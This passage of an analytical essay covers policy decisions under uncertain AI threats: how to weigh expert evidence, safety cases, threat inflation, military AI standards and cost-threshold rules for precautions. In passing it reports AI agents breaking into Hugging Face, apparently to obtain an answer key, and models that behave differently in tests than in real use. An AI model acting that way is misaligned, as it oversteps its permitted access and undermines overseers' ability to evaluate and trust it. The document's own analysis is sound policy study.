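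The weights are as subjective as any probability. There is no rule for deciding whether an ally's trial deserves 0.2 or 0.4. Lohn concedes that experts would still be trying "to quantify the unknowable", and that they have had more practice with probabilities than with weights. But he suggests that people may find it easier to judge how reliable a witness is than whether the witness's claim is true. An analyst who trusts an expert only 30 per cent can scale that expert's weights down to 30 per cent of their original values and treat the rest as uncommitted.

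A more serious problem is that outcomes reveal little about whether an answer was bad. The adviser can point to the 0.9 if the agent disobeys and to the 0.2 if it obeys. An agency that replaced probabilities with these measures would lose the Brier score, the best way to find out whether its analysts are overconfident. Lohn limits this problem by recommending that officials keep asking for a probability and add the two questions about evidence.

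Combining several experts' opinions is harder still. Suppose ten officials read the same company report, and each assigns a belief of 0.05 to a loss of control and none against it. The standard rule for independent evidence would raise their combined belief to 0.40, as if each had separate evidence. Logarithmic pooling, which Lohn describes for experts who share their evidence, would leave it at 0.05. An analyst must therefore find out what each expert's opinion is based on before combining them, and the institute's survey did not collect that information. Even for independent experts, Lohn shows that two accepted rules can give different results, and he admits that some results are paradoxical.

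A range may also fail to settle the commander's decision. Suppose that a manual cut-off switch costs $1 million and would prevent $4 million of damage if the agent disobeyed. The switch is worth buying if the probability of disobedience is above 25 per cent, so the adviser who said 50 per cent has settled the matter. A range from 0.2 to 0.9 does not settle it, even if the commander treats the two figures as limits on the probability, which Lohn warns is not always correct. On the same evidence, a cautious commander would buy the switch and one who wanted stronger proof would wait. The figures at least make it clear that they differ in their attitude to risk, not in their reading of the trials.

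Lohn's questions are more useful than his arithmetic. A minister can ask "How strong is the evidence that this will happen?" and "How strong is the evidence that it won't?" without learning any mathematics, and an adviser can answer in two sentences. The answers would also quickly show when an alarming percentage was based on little evidence.

### Confidence in safety cases

Engineers face a similar problem when they must show that a system is safe. In industries such as nuclear power, they write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They begin with a main claim, such as "this model cannot give a novice useful help with a cyber attack", and divide it into smaller claims until each one rests on a test or other evidence. A reader then wants to know how much confidence the main claim deserves.

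Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to answer that for advanced AI in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), using an argument that a model could not assist with cyber attacks. They found it difficult to quantify their confidence, but the attempt improved the argument. Their method requires reviewers to search for "defeaters", which are reasons why a step in the argument might fail. This resembles Lohn's question about evidence on the other side, except that a reviewer who finds a defeater can often ask the engineers to run another test.

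A safety case has a large advantage over the institute's question because it concerns one system in one use. Someone can repeat the tests behind it, whereas there is no way to test "AI operates outside human control within ten years". Barrett and colleagues also proposed having language models simulate a panel of experts and estimate the confidence in each of the smallest claims in a safety case. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes, so their agreement would add little reason to trust the estimates.

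## When to act on an unconfirmed warning

Acting on an unconfirmed warning can do harm, and so can waiting. The right decision depends on how expensive or disruptive the proposed measure would be as well as how likely the threat is, though debate usually focuses on likelihood. A minor precaution can be worth taking when the probability of the threat is 5 per cent, while a very expensive or disruptive one may not be worth taking at 60 per cent.

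### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about their effects. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Experts also disagree about how much time there is. According to the first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), some thought dangers such as losing control of AI were decades away, while others thought AI could threaten public safety within a few years.

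People who favour early action stress how severe and how fast the harm could be. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) argues that AI may soon pose dangers comparable to those of nuclear power, aviation and hazardous biological research, and could kill thousands of people in a short time. Part of its evidence is that OpenAI rated one of its models a "low" risk in the areas the paper considers, such as hacking and biological threats, and a few months later rated another "medium" in all of them. Two ratings on one company's own scale are weak support for such a forecast, but the proposal based on it is modest. The paper calls for a system for dealing with AI incidents, like those the three older fields already have.

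They also argue that proof may come only with the damage, which is the fear behind the House committee's "failure of imagination". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, though sceptics, concede in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that concrete evidence of a danger to humanity's existence may arrive too late. But they argue that governments still have to choose between speculative dangers, and give alien invasion as an example of one that no government worries much about.

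Waiting does not always produce evidence. Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers know what problems arose while they were building a model and how it did in internal tests, but keep much of this to themselves. A government that waits for proof of danger before demanding those records may never get that proof. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) therefore argues that the first aim of regulation should be to help people find and study the risks.

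They add that calls for more evidence helped to delay regulation of tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. This history is a good reason to distrust a company that asks for more proof while withholding its records, but it does little to support any particular warning about AI. Researchers had counted many smokers' deaths by 1965, but they cannot count the victims of an AI system that does not exist yet.

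### Who gains from alarm

False alarms waste money and damage the credibility of whoever raised them, but they may also benefit somebody. Political scientists have studied this as threat inflation, which *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (Brito and Watkins, 2011) defines as an attempt by elites to create more concern about a threat than a disinterested analysis would justify. Intent is hard to prove, and people can exaggerate without meaning to. In Friedman's experiment, people overrated whichever statement he asked them about.

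Brito and Watkins thought American politicians were exaggerating the danger of cyber attacks. Supporters of new laws often pointed out that hackers probed the Defense Department's computers hundreds of thousands of times a day. Brito and Watkins answered that probing a network is like trying a doorknob to see if the door is locked, so the number is not evidence of a break-in or even of a problem.

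In the months before the invasion of Iraq, anonymous officials told the New York Times that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, and Vice President Cheney then cited the newspaper's story on television to support the same claim. Officials could easily mistake repetition for confirmation with AI too, by counting a company's report, a news article about it and a committee's letter quoting the article as three separate sources.

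*Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, a reply from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, calls Brito and Watkins's conclusions incorrect. Brito and Watkins had their own point of view, since they worked at the Mercatus Center, a research centre that generally opposes regulation. A colleague's 2012 blog post, *Cybersecurity threat inflation watch blood sucking weapons*, mentions two more papers on exaggerated online dangers, both from Mercatus.

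Later events gave the warnings more support. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, malicious software that did about $10 billion of damage by the White House's estimate. It spread partly through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed three months earlier. Brito and Watkins were right that the public evidence in 2011 was thin, but a company that had heeded the warnings and installed updates promptly would have been better protected.

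People exaggerate the benefits of AI as well as its dangers. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of American hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, argues that industry's speculative claims took the place of evidence. One participant valued the technology at no less than $14 quadrillion. An official who believes that figure will think any delay loses too much money, just as one who expects extinction will think any precaution is worthwhile.

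Regulated companies have a further advantage because they know more than the officials who regulate them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes "information capture", in which companies gain control over a decision by supplying large amounts of highly technical information. Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that limits on the computing power used to train AI are vulnerable to this sort of pressure. Nobody has settled what counts as turning AI into a weapon, so governments can easily renegotiate the limits to suit their own industries.

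People can also use alarm about a foreign rival to argue for fewer rules. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), once officials treat a lead in AI as a matter of national survival, they find it very hard to justify serious regulation. Major AI companies used the language of national security when the American government asked for advice on its AI plan. A warning that China may soon have dangerous AI could therefore lead officials to rush their own AI into service before anyone has tested it properly.

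### Safety standards for military AI

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, by Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West (2025), argues that this hurry has already begun to weaken the standards for military software. Khlaaf is the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. The paper starts from the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the wartime atomic bomb project who later developed methods for analysing the risks of nuclear power.

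Starr wanted engineers to measure a risk and democratic institutions to decide how much of it the public should bear. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of everyday life. Engineers now also work to fixed levels of reliability. On one common scale, a safety system at the lowest level may fail up to 10 per cent of the times it is needed, and one at the highest level no more than 0.01 per cent.

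No democratic body has set such limits for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and groups concerned with "AI safety" have filled the gap by warning of an arms race with China and of speculative dangers to human survival. Attention then moved from whether a particular system works safely in a particular job to what a general model might be able to do. The companies also borrowed engineers' terms and changed their meaning. A safety case is supposed to show that a system meets a limit for one stated use, but Google DeepMind described using one to help set the limit. A military buyer who hears the familiar term may assume that the usual checks have been done.

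The Defense Department created Task Force Lima to work out how to evaluate models like those behind ChatGPT. The task force tested general capabilities instead of starting from traditional military safety practice, and it ended with the creation of a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". Yet the Navy's chief information officer had warned that commercial models had inherent security vulnerabilities and were "not recommended for operational use cases".

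The example is good evidence that the department preferred speed to its usual methods, but not that it did so because of speculation about extinction. Competition with China might have had the same effect even if nobody had mentioned extinction. Many of the people who warn of it, including Gladstone's founders, wanted to slow AI down. General tests are also useful. AISI's simulated network helps a government judge what an attacker could do with Mythos Preview. The result is misleading only if an official takes it as proof that the model is reliable enough for a weapon.

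In April 2025, Khlaaf and Myers West dismissed fears about the autonomy of AI models as speculative. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face fifteen months later, which weakened that part of their argument. Their demand for tests of each military system in its intended use is still sound. That demand is itself precautionary, because it would keep AI out of weapons until someone had shown that it was safe there.

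### Comparing the cost with the loss

One rule can accommodate both sides of the argument. Let *p* be the probability that a threat is real, *C* the cost of acting, and *B* the loss that acting would prevent if the threat is real. Acting is worthwhile on average when *p* × *B* is greater than *C*, or

*p* > *C* / *B*

Suppose a ministry hears that an AI agent is about to attack an electricity company. A successful attack would do $1,000 million of damage. Either of two measures would, on its own, halve the damage and so save $500 million. The company could make its staff change their passwords and update their software, which would cost $20 million. Or it could disconnect its control rooms from outside networks, which would cost $375 million because of slower repairs and extra staff. The first measure is worth the money if the probability of a successful attack is above 4 per cent (20 divided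 by 500), and the second only if it is above 75 per cent (375 divided by 500).

The briefing officer tells the minister that the chance of an attack is 90 per cent. If the officer is as overconfident as the officials in Friedman's survey, the actual chance is 58 per cent. The table shows the difference this would make.

| | New passwords and updates | Disconnection |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $20 million | $375 million |
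| Worthwhile above | 4% | 75% |
| Average gain if the chance is 90% | $430 million | $75 million |
| Average gain if the chance is 58% | $270 million | a loss of $85 million |

The minister should order the new passwords whether the probability is 58 or 90 per cent. The overconfidence affects only the decision to disconnect, because only that threshold lies between the two figures. Excessive caution can cause the opposite mistake. If the warning came from a unit as cautious as the Canadian analysts, events it put at 70 per cent might happen 80 per cent of the time, and a minister who took the 70 literally would wrongly decide against disconnecting.

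A risk researcher quoted in an essay by Marcus recommends working out such thresholds before estimating any probability, because the probability matters only in relation to a particular decision. If the ministry is considering only the passwords, for example, its analysts don't need to agree on whether the chance of an attack is 30 or 60 per cent.

### Where the rule strains

Often nobody knows the probability. Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable for governments to use. The rule can still work if every reasonable estimate lies on the same side of the threshold. If estimates range from 20 to 90 per cent, the new passwords are clearly worthwhile, but the rule doesn't settle whether to disconnect. If they range from one in a million to one in ten, even a threshold of 4 per cent falls inside the range. Not knowing the probability is then no reason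 to wait, because someone who cannot estimate the danger cannot be sure that ignoring it is safe.

People may also dispute the size of the loss. If the attack would do $10 billion of damage instead of $1 billion, disconnection becomes worthwhile when the attack is more than 7.5 per cent likely. At $100 billion, the threshold is 0.75 per cent. Someone who cannot show that an attack is likely can therefore justify disconnection by claiming that the attack would do more damage.

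Brito and Watkins describe how the case for invading Iraq used the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" for both nuclear weapons, which were terrible but unlikely, and chemical and biological ones, which were more likely but much less destructive. In an invented example, a chemical attack has an 80 per cent chance of happening and would do 100 units of damage, while a nuclear attack has a 5 per cent chance and would do 1,000. The expected losses are 80 and 50, or 130 in all. A listener who hears "an 80 per cent chance of an attack with weapons of mass destruction" and imagines a nuclear explosion will put the expected loss at 800. People also use "loss of control" for both what happened at Hugging Face and the end of humanity, which can lead to the same mistake. An analyst should estimate the probability and loss of each event separately.

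People pay less attention to whether a proposed measure would work than to whether the threat is real. Gupta and Reddie argue that limits on computing power would do little to stop an enemy from building AI weapons, because small specialised systems running on widely available hardware can be dangerous enough. If a measure costs $20 million and prevents only 2 per cent of a $1,000 million loss, it saves at most $20 million, so the government gains nothing by adopting it even if the attack is certain.

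The rule also assumes that a government cares only about average losses. Most people pay more for insurance than they expect to get back, because a ruinous loss is worse for them than many small payments. For the same reason, a government may reasonably act somewhat below the threshold when a loss would be very hard to recover from.

### Waiting for a test result

Besides acting immediately or doing nothing, a company can usually wait for more information. Suppose investigators could find out for certain within a month whether the agent will attack, and the chance that it will is 90 per cent. If the company disconnects its control rooms immediately, its average total cost is $825 million, which is the $375 million plus 90 per cent of the remaining $500 million of damage. If it waits and disconnects only if the investigators confirm the threat, the average falls to about $788 million.

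The danger is that the attack comes while the company waits. On these figures, waiting to disconnect is still the better choice unless a real attacker has more than a one-in-three chance of striking within the month. But waiting to change the passwords could save the company only $20 million, so it should change them at once if that chance is above about one in 200.

No investigation is completely reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, so a model that behaves well in a test may not behave well in real use. A test is worth waiting for only if some possible result would change the decision.

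Waiting to act on a warning can also be irreversible. Once a company publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them, but a company that holds them back can still publish next year. An unsure official should therefore ask which choice leaves the other one open. That test favours holding back the weights, and it favours waiting before a military strike on a country suspected of an attack.

### Measures that officials can undo

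A reversible measure costs less when the warning turns out to be false, so it needs a lower probability to justify it.

| Measure | Main cost if the warning is false | How easily officials can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Demanding a company's logs | Staff time and some loss of secrecy | They can stop asking, but cannot unlearn what they read |
| Setting deadlines for software updates | Staff time and the occasional faulty update | Easily |
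| Restricting a new model to selected users | Delayed sales and research | Easily |
| Outlawing models above a set size | Lost products, and an advantage for foreign rivals | Slowly, by changing the law |
| Retaliating against a suspected state | Injury to the innocent, and perhaps a war | Not at all |

Officials can set an expiry date for a drastic measure, but emergency powers tend to be extended or made permanent. Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of September 2001 and set expiry dates for 16 of its surveillance provisions. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The other two lapsed only in 2020, after several extensions. The dates had some value because they forced Congress to review the powers, but a minister who approves a temporary measure should consider the consequences if it became permanent.

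A staged response begins with the cheap measures and adds others as the evidence improves. In the electricity example, new passwords would halve the expected damage to $500 million. Disconnection would then prevent only half of the remaining damage, or $250 million, but would still cost $375 million, so it would not be worth the money even if the attack were certain. This assumes that the two measures work independently. If the new passwords fail to keep the agent out, the company may have to reconsider disconnection.

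AI companies already use staged measures. Bengio and colleagues describe releases that begin with a small group of users, and "if-then commitments", in which a company states in advance which safeguards it will apply if a model can do some dangerous thing. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They did not wait for evidence that a model had helped anyone. Under the decision rule, this was sensible if the safeguards imposed little burden, but being unable to rule out a danger would not be enough to justify outlawing the models.

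These commitments are weak because the companies make them only to themselves. Bengio and colleagues found that the commitments rarely set numerical limits on acceptable risk, and that outsiders have done little to check whether companies keep them. A study of earlier voluntary promises found that companies had kept them unevenly. A defence ministry could do better by writing down in advance what evidence would trigger each step and who has the authority to order it.

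It also helps to choose measures that will still make sense if the first explanation is wrong. On 7 August 2026, The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* called for stronger federal oversight because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face "to steal an answer key". METR published a different account of their motive 19 days later. After that correction, a law that only required companies to secure their answer keys would have made little sense, but the case for oversight still held because a government would want to know about such a break-in whatever the motive.

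### Whether false alarms dull the response

Israel's experience in 1973 suggests that officials respond less after a false alarm. That spring, the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, thought a war with Egypt unlikely, but the army raised its alert level anyway. No attack came. In October Zeira again thought war unlikely, and Israel did not fully mobilise its reserves until the morning that Egypt and Syria attacked. The false alarm in spring had probably made Zeira's judgment more credible. However, Israeli commanders also believed that Egypt would not fight until it had better aircraft, and this belief could have misled them even without the false alarm.

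In the winter of 2021–22, the American and British governments warned that Russia was about to invade Ukraine. Some European officials were doubtful, partly because they remembered the intelligence on Iraq. French analysts also thought an invasion would be too damaging for Russia. These episodes can't show how much of the doubt came from past false alarms. A proper test would give the same warning to many officials who had experienced different numbers of false alarms, and compare what they did.

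Some loss of trust after false alarms is reasonable. Suppose a minister thinks a new source is equally likely to be good, with 80 per cent of its warnings true, or poor, with 20 per cent true. Its first warning then has a 50 per cent chance of being true. The chance falls to 32 per cent after one false alarm and about 24 per cent after two. The minister would be right to stop taking measures that need a probability of 40 per cent. But the chance can never fall below 20 per cent, so the minister should go on taking precautions that need only 4 per cent rather than ignore the source altogether.

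A warning may have been sound even if the threat never materialises. If a source gives twenty separate threats a 5 per cent chance each, about nineteen should come to nothing. A minister who took a minor precaution every time would have acted correctly, even though the precautions might come to seem pointless. This result should not damage the source's credibility, but it should if the source had given each threat a 90 per cent chance. If the source said only that an attack "could" happen, the minister cannot use the outcomes to judge how reliable it is.

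A warning can look like a false alarm because the precaution worked. If the electricity company changes its passwords and the agent fails to get in, nothing visible happens, and the staff may conclude that the ministry wasted their time. To find out whether the agent tried, the company has to search its logs for failed attempts to use the old passwords.
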